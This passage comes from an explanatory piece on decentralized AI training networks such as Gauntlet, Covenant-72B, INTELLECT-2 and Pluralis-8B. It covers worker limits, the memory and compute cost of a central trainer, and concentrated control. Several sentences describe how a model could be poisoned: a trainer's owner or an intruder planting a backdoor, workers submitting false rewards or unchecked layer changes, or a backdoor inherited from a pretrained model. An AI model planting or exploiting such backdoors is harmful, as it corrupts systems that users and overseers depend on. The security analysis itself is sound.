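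The worst outcomes occur when a network lacks its main limit on what workers can do. In Gauntlet, one update could replace or destroy the model if updates weren't scaled to equal length. A pipeline worker can change its layers as it likes if nobody checks the parameters. A trajectory network is comparably vulnerable if the trainer accepts false rewards, but the trainer's learning rate still limits each step.

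### The price of a central trainer

A central trainer needs enough hardware to hold and update the full model. A common setup uses 16 bytes per parameter for the weights, the gradients and Adam's running averages. For 72 billion parameters, that is about 1.2 TB before counting activations. This is why each worker in *Covenant-72B* needed eight large GPUs and still had to move some of this data off them when it wasn't in use. A model with a trillion parameters would need about 14 times as much memory, which a pipeline could spread over many small machines.

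The trainer also has to compute all the gradients. In INTELLECT-2, the trainer did only about 18% of the total computation. In ordinary pre-training, however, the text already exists, so nearly all the computation is for gradients. A trajectory network therefore can't distribute pre-training across its workers. It has to start from a model that someone else has trained, and it inherits any backdoor in that model.

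Everyone must also trust the trainer. Its owner, or anyone who broke into it, could plant a backdoor without submitting anything to a validator. Workers in Covenant-72B had more protection because they could download the accepted updates and compute the next model themselves.

But networks without a central trainer still have powerful participants. In Gauntlet's original version, the validator with the most money at stake supplied the list of accepted workers and the saved models for newcomers. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that Covenant AI later accused Jacob Steeves, who co-founded Bittensor and co-wrote the Gauntlet paper, of controlling the wider network. Steeves rejected some of the company's claims and denied being able to suspend its payments, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026).

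Control of the hardware can be concentrated too. Pluralis describes its 8.6-billion-parameter run, Pluralis-8B, as open, but its own dashboard showed the company supplying 92% of the computing power and outside contributors 8%. At that point, contributors depended on the company almost as much as they would have on a central trainer.
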